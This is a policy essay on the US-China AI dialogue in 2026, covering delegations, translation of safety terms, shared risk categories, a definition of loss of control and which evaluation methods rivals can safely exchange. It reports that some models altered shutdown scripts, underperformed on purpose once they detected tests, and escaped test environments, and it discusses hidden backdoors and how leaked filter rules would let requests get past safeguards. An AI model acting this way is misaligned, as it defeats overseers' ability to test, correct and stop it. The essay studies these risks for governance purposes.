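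Hass and Singer were both outside government in 2024, and the harshest judgments of the Geneva meeting come from Americans. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua University collection, call it "a cautious but meaningful step". Timing also hurt the dialogue, because the American presidential election was less than six months away and the next administration had little interest in a second round. Better preparation might have improved the meeting but still not saved the dialogue.

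RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that no one can fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship. The choice of delegates can still limit how much other disputes enter the talks. A specialist in testing models, unlike an official responsible for all of US-China relations, has no duty to raise the whole list of grievances.

### The trade channel in 2026

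The 2026 talks began with trade negotiators coordinating AI issues, a role that diplomats and science officials had held in 2024, as Yao Xu and colleagues noted that May in Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). One practical reason they saw for the change was that the trade teams already had a frequent and stable channel. They also expected the change to pull the talks towards trade questions, especially export controls.

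The trade teams' record is the best argument for using them. By September 2026 they had held eight rounds of talks, while the 2024 AI dialogue had met only once. He Lifeng is a vice-premier, and Bessent travels with Trump to his meetings with Xi, so either man can take a problem to his president within days. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks this access matters especially in Beijing, where officials need a "green light from the top" before they can engage. Bessent also has his own reason to care about AI risks, because protecting American banks is part of a treasury secretary's job, and Singer notes that he has warned of large AI-driven attacks on them.

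But the negotiators also have to spend time on trade. After they met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, Bessent told reporters only that the two sides had discussed trade and AI and would meet again (Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)). The Chinese commerce ministry's account, in Global Times, lists the AI dialogue after tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement.

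Officials who negotiate several subjects at once are likely to trade one against another. If Bessent needs a tariff concession, he could agree to drop an awkward question about how a Chinese company tests its models. He Lifeng could postpone an AI session to protest a new chip rule. Both could do this while caring about AI safety, because a trade negotiator's job is to weigh one interest against another.

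The other weakness is an apparent lack of technical expertise. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that China wanted technical rather than political talks and would spend a month deciding which ministries to send. The main accounts of the New York meeting name the trade negotiators but no AI specialist. The negotiators were able to agree that an incident channel should exist, but without specialists they would not know which details matter when comparing two tests of a model's ability to hack into a bank.

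Replacing the trade leads, Bessent and He, would still be a mistake, because nobody else has shown that they can keep the two governments meeting. It would be better to keep them as sponsors and leave the sessions to people who work on AI full time.

### Who can test a model

No single body in either country has both the authority to hold back a dangerous model and the most experience testing for extreme risks.

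| Body | Authority over companies | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US Commerce Department) | Little of its own; works mainly through voluntary agreements | Help with hacking, biological and chemical weapons; security of Chinese open-weight models |
| US national laboratories (Energy Department) | None; they hold classified knowledge of weapons | Help with nuclear weapons, and some biological risks |
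| American developers | Decide what to release, within the law | Their own models, usually in most depth |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) | Can keep an AI service from the Chinese public | Mainly banned or harmful content |
| China's industry ministry | Regulates the industry | Security and reliability, through a research academy it oversees |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | None; represents a network of institutions abroad | Little itself; its members run tests |
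| State-backed laboratories, such as Shanghai AI Lab | None | Hacking, biological risks, deception, self-copying |

The obvious American choice is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. Most of its work is unclassified, and its staff can discuss methods without revealing details of one company's product. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issues the chip export controls and is not run by Bessent. In September 2025 CAISI also published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the Commerce Secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. Chinese testers may wonder whether anything they show CAISI will be used in another such warning.

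Scientists at the US national laboratories know the most about whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work, but they are the least suitable people to send to the talks. After the Cox Report of 1999, a meeting between American weapons scientists and Chinese AI experts would be easy to attack in Congress, even if nobody mentioned a weapon. The laboratory scientists would be more useful beforehand, advising the delegation on which questions it should not answer.

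American companies have the most practical experience. Singer wants the government to work closely with them, partly so that officials do not accidentally reveal trade secrets or national security information, but he warns that the companies have their own interests. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, goes further and wants scientists and company experts to join the talks. It argues that scientists would help make the dialogue less political by concentrating on shared technical problems such as benchmarks.

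That argument works better for academics than for companies. While the dispute over distillation remains unresolved, an engineer from an American or Chinese developer would have good reason to listen carefully and say little. Companies can instead brief their own country's delegation before a session and attend only when both sides agree that a question needs them.

China divides the work differently. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot from the public until its developer has passed a security review, which is more formal power than CAISI has. But its reviews developed out of the control of online content. The published standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, many of them about politics or social order. The regulator's experts could explain well how to run a compulsory review of hundreds of models, but they may have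 less to say about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks are more like those of American developers than the regulator's question lists are, but the lab cannot order a company to change anything.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, presented in Paris in February 2025, represents China at meetings with foreign AI safety institutes, so it looks like CAISI's natural partner. It is a network whose members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and a research academy under the industry ministry, which makes it a convenient way to find Chinese experts. But American officials should not treat its agreement as the government's, and they should ask which ministry will act on what its members learn.

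CAISI's testers will probably learn most from Shanghai AI Lab, but any measure that requires Chinese companies to act will need the Cyberspace Administration or the industry ministry. A session would need the lab and at least one of these agencies to have both technical knowledge and authority over companies.

### The American framework for access before release

Authority is also unclear on the American side. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, because of that month's export controls on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

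A Chinese delegate could fairly ask who tests a model during those 30 days, what they test for, and what happens if the model fails. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Days later, in the speech The Straits Times reported, Bessent offered to discuss this kind of testing with China.

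Some of the secrecy may be justified, since a published list of tests would help companies prepare for them. But an American official who described the system to Chinese counterparts would be telling Beijing what the administration had withheld from the American public, and members of Congress who distrust the dialogue would notice. The easiest solution is to publish an outline of the framework first, including who runs the tests, what kinds of danger they cover and who decides afterwards. China has published the rules of its own reviews, though outsiders learn little about how particular models fared.

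### What unofficial talks contribute

Unofficial meetings between experts began well before the governments' dialogue and continued when it lapsed. The longest series on AI and national security, run by Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, started in October 2019. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues, and published reports on the results, including three on terminology. The experts have discussed loss of control, AI-assisted hacking, biological risks and confidence-building measures.

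Experts in unofficial dialogues can try out ideas that officials cannot yet discuss. David Edelman, who takes part for Brookings and has worked in government, says in the Brookings podcast that governments have "total deniability" about the results and can adopt some, all or none of them. He adds that officials rarely have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of each question. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, similarly told DefenseScoop (2024) before an unofficial US-China meeting in Thailand in May 2024 that participants could be candid about subjects their governments might be unable to discuss.

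It is harder to show that unofficial talks change policy. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings with helping to lay the groundwork for the Geneva talks. If they are right, that groundwork did not include an agreed agenda, which Hass says was missing. Most claims for the value of unofficial talks also come from people who organise or attend them. Their best evidence is that when the two governments start to agree on terms, they can begin with three published reports and call on people who have spent seven years learning how the other side uses the same words.

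The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together a different group, mostly senior scientists. They first met in Britain in October 2023, with the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao among the leading figures. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Neither government has adopted the list. However, Yao and another participant, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the Chinese government, became prominent figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association. This suggests that the meetings helped form a group in China with access to officials, though its members were already influential and might have founded something similar anyway.

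Unofficial experts can help the AI dialogue most by working on a question shortly before officials need it. For example, the two working chairs could ask a group of these experts to compare how each country defines a serious incident and to deliver a short paper a month before the session. Officials would then start the session knowing where the two countries disagree.

### A delegation that could do the work

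Most of the people the talks need already have government jobs. Each side would fill five roles:

- A political lead. Bessent and He Lifeng would open the dialogue, approve its programme and step in when it stalls, without sitting through the technical sessions.
- A working chair at about the level of an American assistant secretary or a Chinese director-general, as in Geneva. This time AI should be the main job of both, and each should have the power to settle the agenda.
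- Three or four testers who have run evaluations themselves. On the American side they would come mainly from CAISI. On the Chinese side at least one should come from Shanghai AI Lab or a similar laboratory, and one from the regulator.
- An incident officer from the office that will answer the new channel, which neither government had named by mid-November, according to EconoTimes.
- A security reviewer, who decides before each session what the delegation may show and keeps the joint record of what both sides did show.

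Two standing working groups, one on testing and one on incidents, would be enough to start with. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said at the October event at Brookings that a meaningful result of the next round would be to turn it into "a structured ongoing dialogue", China Daily reported. The groups should meet every two or three months, by video if necessary, because new models appear about that often. If they met yearly, as the navies do, they would always be discussing old models. The working chairs could meet twice a year. The same testers should attend each time, since they may need two sessions just to learn what the other side means by a passed test.

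At least three weeks before each session, the chairs should exchange participants' names and job descriptions and a draft agenda. That would have exposed the problem in Geneva early enough to fix it. If one side proposes a red-teaming specialist and the other a trade lawyer, the chairs can change the list or the subject. They should also set the date of the next session before the current one ends, so that a government would have to cancel a meeting publicly rather than just not arrange one.

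One unproductive session does not prove that the participants are badly matched. Hass says in the Brookings podcast that, in seven years of meetings with Chinese experts, some rounds seemed to achieve nothing before a sudden advance. Better warning signs are a chair who must refer every agenda change to his capital, or testers who read prepared statements and cannot answer questions about how they ran a test. A delegation that changes completely between sessions is another warning sign, because the work then has to start again.

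Officials should also watch who announces the results. After Shenzhen, Bessent announced the presidents' agreement on military AI, AsiaOne reported. He could report what he had heard, but a treasury secretary cannot tell American commanders what the agreement requires of them, and his counterpart, He Lifeng, does not command China's armed forces. If the dialogue takes up the agreement, both delegations will need someone from their defence ministries. Neither government listed anyone from those ministries in Geneva.

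## Agreeing on terms and a short list of risks

The two governments promised in September 2026 to exchange views on the risks of AI but did not say which risks. According to Brookings (2025), American and Chinese experts who have met unofficially since 2019 found early on that, without shared definitions, they could not tell exactly what the other side thought. Officials have less time than academics, so they could start by defining the few terms that later promises will depend on and choosing three or four risks to discuss first.

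### Words that divide differently in Chinese and English

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for accidents, such as a model deleting a hospital's records by mistake, and "security" for deliberate harm, such as a thief copying the model. *Anquan* is translated as "safety" in the English title of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), China's main official list of AI risks, but as "security" when TC260 is described as a "cybersecurity" standards committee.

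American officials often choose between "safety" and "security" on purpose, but a Chinese translation can hide the choice because *anquan* means both. The Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute in 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, and the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree translates its title as promoting frontier AI innovation and *anquan*. Someone who reads only the Chinese title cannot tell whether the order is meant to prevent accidents or stop attackers. Delegates can avoid most of this confusion by saying what would cause the harm they have in mind.

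"Control" is harder to agree on. American researchers usually mean that people can direct and stop an AI system. Xiao reports that Xi urged countries in July to keep AI "secure and controllable". Chinese banking regulators used the same phrase in 2014 rules that pushed banks towards domestic technology. To a Chinese official, a controllable system may be one that obeys its operator, one that no foreign supplier can switch off, or both.

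Chinese also has two common words for what English speakers call an incident: *shijian*, which covers any notable event, and *shigu*, which means an accident, usually a harmful one for which someone may be held responsible. If an interpreter uses *shigu* when the two sides discuss the incident channel, Chinese officials may expect a call only after harm has occurred, while the Americans expect to hear about near misses too.

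The governments' different names for the technology are easier to deal with. Washington can keep "super intelligence" and Beijing can keep "AI" if the chairs record that both names refer to the same systems. The chairs should then list those systems, for example general-purpose models and the agents built on them, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions.

### Two glossaries

The experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have worked on this problem since before the official talks resumed. Each team wrote its own glossary, although China Daily describes the result as a shared one. The teams defined terms in their own ways, rather than trying to agree on common definitions, so that each could see where the other differed.

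According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American team took its definitions from government publications where it could and stressed that none is official. The team published the first terms in August 2024, then added nine in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Many of the later terms concern risk. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two teams proposed 20 risk terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025 and defined nine.

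Some of the differences would matter in a negotiation. The Americans define transparency as the extent to which people can get information about an AI system. The Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), adds that transparency must not harm national interests. A Chinese delegate who promises transparency may therefore be promising less than an American delegate expects.

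The entries on autonomous weapons differ more. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Chinese entry, which quotes a 2022 government paper, separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features, including that nobody can stop it after activation. A drone that selects and attacks targets by itself but can be recalled is therefore an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but not one that China would prohibit.

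A precise definition can also be useless if its threshold is too high. In the American glossary, a catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a country's population, or make half of its infrastructure or habitable land unusable. Officials who adopted this definition would exclude most of the events they fear. Twenty percent of Americans is about 68 million people, so an engineered epidemic that killed ten million of them and did no other lasting harm would not qualify.

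Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part in the dialogue, raises a more basic worry in an article published by Tsinghua CISS. Dong argues that defining a risk is a form of power, because people who get their definition accepted as scientific consensus also influence which technologies others restrict. That is a good reason to start from both glossaries rather than an American draft.

The AI delegations could also spend too long on definitions, since they probably need only about six terms. In 2015 the five recognised nuclear powers published a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms after several years of work led by China, and the glossary had little visible effect on their policies.

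### The paper on non-state actors

The same dialogue has produced a set of essays on how criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors might misuse AI. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan lists seven dangers, from cyberattacks and deepfakes to cheap autonomous drones, and singles out biological weapons. One American and two Chinese experts reply to him.

Chan makes three proposals. The two countries could agree on safety guidelines for releasing models, so that an attacker refused by one country's model cannot simply turn to a less careful one from the other. They could tell each other about attempts at misuse, including typical requests and possible suspects. They could also set up an emergency channel, which would help if a criminal group disguised an attack as the other government's work.

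All three respondents support cooperation, but they doubt different parts of the plan. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings points out that computers and biological laboratories are much harder to monitor than nuclear plants. He also doubts that the United States and China can stop others from misusing technologies that the two countries are deploying against each other. Qi Haotian of Peking University wants small, specific steps that do not slow the spread of useful AI to poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng thinks a deal between only two countries would leave attackers free to use systems from elsewhere, and wants to extend any understanding through the United Nations.

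The contributors did not settle who counts as a malicious actor. In 2020 the United States took the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, off one of its terrorism lists, while China still treats it as a terrorist organisation. A Chinese request for information about suspects could therefore turn into an argument about Xinjiang. There are also hackers who work for a government and steal for themselves. The delegations can avoid both problems at first by describing methods of misuse without naming anyone.

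### What the two countries have written about the risks

TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, six days before the New York talks. The framework sorts risks into flaws in the technology, dangers from its use, and wider effects on society. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said the framework is guidance, not binding law, though regulators can measure companies against it.

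TC260 has become more concerned about loss of control with each edition. In 2025 it made preventing loss of control a principle, China Daily reported. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also found growing Chinese concern about the abuse of open-source models. In the 2026 edition, the committee gives AI agents and robots their own sections and describes behaviour that companies have already reported. Some models altered shutdown scripts to keep working. Others deliberately performed worse once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

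In the preface to the 2026 edition of its framework, TC260 warns that AI models are beginning to improve themselves at an accelerating pace, and that the speed and direction of the technology may go beyond what people can foresee and control. The committee prepared the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which probably makes the subject safer for Chinese officials to raise.

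Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI first published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The framework is closer to the safety policies of American developers and covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or released further until the danger is dealt with.

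No single American document covers the same ground. The White House presented its March 2026 National Policy Framework as a response to a patchwork of state laws (Yao and Lin, 2026, *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). Xiao describes the June 2026 executive order and presidential memorandum as mainly about cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use. The July 2025 AI Action Plan also covers biological risks and calls for research on how to control AI systems.

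The International AI Safety Report could help the two sides compare these documents. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations prepared the 2026 edition (Liu and Yuan, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, 2026). It sorts risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, meaning broad effects on society such as job losses. It makes no specific policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025), so a government can use its categories without accepting any policy.

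| Risk | China's framework | US policy documents | International report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes, as misuse |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes (2025 edition) | Yes | Yes, as misuse |
| Loss of control | Yes, and preventing it is a principle | As a research subject | Yes, as malfunction |
| Failures in critical infrastructure | Yes, through attacks and faulty robots | Yes, mainly through attacks | Partly, through attacks and unreliable systems |
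| Effects on jobs and society | Yes | Mostly as economic policy | Yes, as systemic risk |
| Foreign export controls | Yes, as a supply-chain risk | No, a policy tool | No |

The last row shows why a Chinese delegate might bring up chips in a session on *anquan* without meaning to change the subject. TC260's list of risks to AI includes "individual countries" using export controls to cut off chips and software. The Americans could accept that this is a Chinese category and still leave export controls to the trade talks.

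Loss of control is harder to match because TC260's framework splits it across three categories. The framework treats a model that deceives its testers as a flaw in the technology, an agent that launches a cyberattack on its own as a danger of use, and AI that escapes human control altogether as a wider effect on society. The International AI Safety Report would probably class all three as malfunctions. Delegates who compare only the two documents' headings could miss this overlap.

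GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic dangers. The table shows agreement on which risks matter, but not on their order of importance. Xue Lan of Tsinghua calls loss of control the most concerning of the three main types of risk, according to Pekingnology. American policy, by contrast, has concentrated on attackers.

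### Four candidate topics

Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation, and considers systemic risks, such as harm to children, the least sensitive. Discussing systemic risks might improve relations, but education and labour officials could do that without taking up the time of people who test models. Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, would begin with risks that cross borders. Qi Haotian argued in a 2025 journal article that cooperation depends on how serious a risk is and how readily people can identify it, and that technical problems are usually easier to identify than slow, indirect effects.

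AI-enabled cyberattack meets all of these tests. Chinese and Western scientists who met in London in April 2026 warned that non-state actors with limited skills could acquire some state-level hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The subject is sensitive because each government also hacks the other, so the delegations should discuss only attacks by criminals. They could start by asking at which step of an attack on a bank a current model helps an unskilled criminal most. Both sides could answer from criminal cases and companies' published reports on misuse.

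Biological and chemical misuse offers an equally strong common interest, since an epidemic would spread across borders. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to help make biological weapons. But experts who discuss this in detail can end up teaching each other how to make a weapon, and each government may suspect the other of running a secret programme. The two sides could begin by discussing what companies in each country must check before selling made-to-order DNA, since an attacker who gets instructions from a model still needs the materials.

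Discussing loss of control would require revealing the fewest military secrets, and neither government gains from losing control of its own systems. But the subject is embarrassing for both countries, because Chinese leaders have promised that AI will always remain under human control and American companies do not want customers to think their products might escape it. The two sides should therefore start with standards rather than past failures, by asking what a person must always be able to do to a running agent. Likely answers include pausing it, seeing what it has done, withdrawing its access to other systems and shutting it down.

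Failures in critical infrastructure could do the most immediate damage. Xiao warns that in a tense period one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. But sharing details of how a power grid works, or where it is weak, would also reveal targets. The delegations can begin with energy, transport, water, finance and communications, which are on both countries' published lists of critical infrastructure. The terms still differ, because China's rules protect "critical information infrastructure", meaning networks and computer systems, while the American list also covers physical assets such as dams.

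Infrastructure is better treated as a place where harm occurs than as a separate risk. A power cut can result from a criminal's attack or from an AI agent that nobody can stop, and the two need different safeguards. Of the three remaining topics, the two sides would do best to start with cyberattack and loss of control, then add biological misuse once their security reviewers have agreed on what experts may not discuss.

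### Working out a definition of loss of control

Both expert glossaries define loss of control, though neither definition is official. In the American one, people "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", perhaps because it pursues the wrong goals, deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese team found no settled definition in Chinese writing on AI, so it proposed its own in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Under that definition, an AI system is out of control if it does not operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

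The "or" makes the Chinese definition much broader. A chatbot that invents a refund policy has failed to do what its owner intended, so it meets the first condition even if the owner can correct it in a minute. The Chinese entry also includes terrorists' use of AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In such cases the existing controls on dangerous knowledge have failed, but the AI system may have done what its user asked. The American glossary has no such category under loss of control, and American specialists would normally call these cases misuse.

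The two teams also explain the problem differently. The Chinese entry quotes TC260's 2025 framework on AI that develops self-awareness and competes with people for control. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, but testers can check whether a model stops when told to.

A working definition of loss of control could leave out the causes and cover any case in which an AI system acts outside the direction of whoever is running it, in a way they cannot readily stop. If the definition referred to the developer instead, a terrorist's use of an open-weight model would count, because the developer neither directs that use nor can stop it.

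| Case | American experts' definition | Chinese experts' definition | Working definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a refund policy, and its owner corrects it | No | Yes | No |
| An agent disables its shutdown script and keeps working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A terrorist gets weapon instructions from a model that answers as asked | No | Yes | No, this is misuse |
| An agent breaks into another company's network, and its operator stops it with one command | Unclear | Yes | No |

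Some Chinese experts may object to the last answer, because a break-in is serious even if it ends quickly. The governments could still agree to report such an event without having to call it loss of control.

Each government could use this wording and keep its own policy. China could continue to treat leaked weapons knowledge as loss of control in its domestic rules, provided its delegates called it misuse in the dialogue. The United States would not have to accept that AI might become self-aware or agree to slow AI development. Both should add that the definition does not decide legal responsibility. The Chinese entry suggests borrowing tests from international law that help decide when a state is responsible for an armed group it controls. If delegates used "control" in that sense, a government that reported losing control of a system might seem to be denying responsibility for the damage.

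The translators would still have to decide whether "readily" becomes *jishi* ("in time") or *qingyi* ("easily") in Chinese. An agent that a large team can stop within a minute fits only *jishi*, and one that a single engineer can stop after a week of waiting fits only *qingyi*. The word is meant to identify systems that keep doing damage after somebody has tried to stop them, so *jishi* is the better choice. To catch such differences, each delegation should have its own translator translate the other side's text back into the original language before the chairs approve it.

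## Exchanging methods of testing and mitigation

Once the delegations have agreed on which risks to discuss, they can compare how each country tests its models for those risks and what it does about the results. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange testing practices, The Straits Times reported. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, would also have them share mitigation methods, such as ways to make a model do what its users intend and to keep it inside a safe environment.

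Some parts of a test for a dangerous ability are risky to share, because tasks that test whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems can also help train a model to do it. But much of a test's reliability depends on ordinary procedure, such as how many attempts the model gets and who marks the answers. Testers can describe these procedures without sharing the tasks.

### How testers measure a dangerous ability

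Most evaluations of this kind have six steps: threat model, tasks, elicitation, scoring, threshold and decision. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers hacking in a similar order and adds tests by outside organisations. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model would help criminals rob a bank by hacking its computers.

The team begins with a threat model, a description of who might do the harm, how they would do it and what stops them today. It might describe a gang that can buy stolen passwords but can't move through a bank's internal network. The AI model adds to the danger only if it helps with a step the gang can't do alone. Testers can safely share this general version with a rival, since it resembles what security companies publish. A detailed version would name the banks with weak defences and might draw on intelligence about real gangs.

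The testers then turn the difficult steps into tasks. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a practice network and can reach it only by exploiting a flaw. The testers can tell a rival how many tasks there are, which skills they cover and how long each takes a human expert. The tasks themselves are more sensitive, both because they teach hacking and because a developer that has seen them could train its model to fail them and look harmless while keeping the underlying ability.

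The next step is elicitation, in which the testers give the model tools, write its instructions and set a limit on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. They also have to consider whether the model has recognised the test and is doing badly on purpose. Google checks for this in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Elicitation methods are often the most sensitive part of a test, because a technique that raises a model's score can also make the model more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step." This instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. A team can disclose its basic settings, including the token limit and the number of attempts, while keeping its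 best prompts and any extra training private.

To score the attempts, testers need a rule for what counts as success. If the task is to find a hidden string, scoring is simple because the model either finds it or doesn't. Answers about making a pathogen have to be judged by an expert or a second AI model. Testers can share the marking rules and how often the judge makes mistakes. They should not share marked answers to questions about weapons, because those would reveal the correct answers, which are dangerous.

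The threshold is the score at which the developer or the government must act. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets out an approach to mitigation for each type of risk. Explaining a published threshold reveals nothing sensitive, but disclosing an unpublished one would show a rival how much danger a government will tolerate, and perhaps which attacks it thinks it cannot stop.

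The last step is deciding whether to release the model, add safeguards, restrict it to selected customers or hold it back. Delegates can explain who decides and what the options are, using a public case such as Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview. Discussing an unannounced model would reveal how far ahead its developer is.

### Why a threshold needs a protocol

Two governments could agree on a threshold and still disagree about which models cross it. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

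1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65 percent. A team that allows one attempt will report 10 percent, while a team that allows ten and counts any success will report 65 percent. If the agreed threshold is 50 percent, the same model is acceptable in one capital and dangerous in the other.

The right number of attempts depends on the threat model, since a criminal trying to unlock a stolen file at home can use all ten, but a criminal whose first mistake sets off an alarm has only one.

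Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that lacks a necessary idea on the first attempt will often lack it on the tenth. The figure for ten attempts then lies between 10 and 65 percent, and testers have to measure it. A useful threshold therefore specifies the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools, the token limit and the marking rule along with the score.

### Which areas rivals can share safely

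Bucknall and colleagues work mainly at universities and research institutes in Britain and North America, and include Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer. They propose judging joint work on AI safety by four risks:

- It could advance the most capable AI systems anywhere, including their harmful abilities.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the defences of a power grid.
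- It could give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these criteria to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main concern | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security systems | Less difficult |
| Protocols and best practices | A common standard for companies' safety frameworks | Governments may shape standards to favour their own industries | Less difficult |
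| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A rival may use it to build harmful systems | More difficult |
| Evaluations | A joint test of hacking ability | Testers may reveal elicitation methods or national secrets | More difficult |

Parts of the two more difficult areas carry little risk, which matters for the AI dialogue because Bessent's offer concerns evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid either area. They see little danger in sharing the general software that runs a test, or in studying how to make tests more reliable. They are also comfortable with joint tests of less sensitive behaviour, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. Their concerns are mainly about elicitation, subjects close to national security, and giving a rival access to one's own models and machines.

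An agreement on how to describe a test would count as a protocol in the paper's scheme, so the delegations can do much of the exchange in one of the easier areas. That area still carries some political risk. The paper notes that governments and companies tend to use international standards to advance their own interests, although the most influential standards bodies still work well.

The paper has limits as a guide for negotiators. Its conclusions rest on reasoning and historical examples, since nobody has counted the leaks from past exchanges on AI safety. It assesses the risks of cooperation but not the specific benefits in each area, so a subject that is safe to discuss may still not be worth a session. It also appeared in April 2025, a year before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and hacking tests are probably more sensitive now.

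### A graded list for the two delegations

Applying the four criteria to the six steps of an evaluation gives a rough order in which to share, beginning with the safest material:

1. Published standards and reporting formats. The two sides could agree on a one-page form to accompany every test result. It would give the exact version of the model, the number of tasks and attempts, the token limit, the tools, the language and the method of marking. It would reveal almost nothing secret, and without it neither side can interpret the other's scores.
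2. Test protocols without the tasks. Each team would explain how it chooses tasks, checks that they work, trains its markers and handles a model that seems to know it is in a test. This would reveal how thorough the team is, which is partly the point of the exchange.
3. Results on open-weight models. Both sides can download the same model, so each can check the other's result. But a report that a particular model is good at hacking also tells criminals which one to download. The teams should warn the developer first, and leave out the prompts that worked.
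4. Lessons about mitigation. Failures may be more useful than successes here, because a developer can avoid a mistake without copying anyone's product. Lessons vary a great deal in sensitivity, so a security reviewer should check each one. The exact rules of a filter that blocks harmful requests should stay private, since anyone who has them can write a request that gets through.
5. Material to withhold. This includes biological and chemical task sets with their answers, software flaws that nobody has repaired, the strongest elicitation methods and results on unreleased models.

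The third grade could easily become an argument about China's products, because Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models. Testing one American and one Chinese model in each round would make it fairer. Both teams should agree beforehand on whether either government may publish the results, given how the Commerce Secretary used an earlier American evaluation of DeepSeek.

Some material in the last grade may become easier to handle. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure environments in which testers can evaluate a model while keeping the test data private. If the method proves reliable, one side could learn how a model scored on a biological test without seeing the questions. Until then, the two sides can at least tell each other that they test for biological risks and how often.

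### Joint tests by the AI safety institutes

Other countries have already tried the first three grades together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024, without China. Before its first meeting, in San Francisco, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of one model as a "proof-of-concept", according to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Two larger exercises followed, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the second exercise, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third.

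| | Second exercise | Third exercise, fraud and data leaks | Third exercise, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | One closed and one open-weight model, unnamed | Two open models, unnamed |
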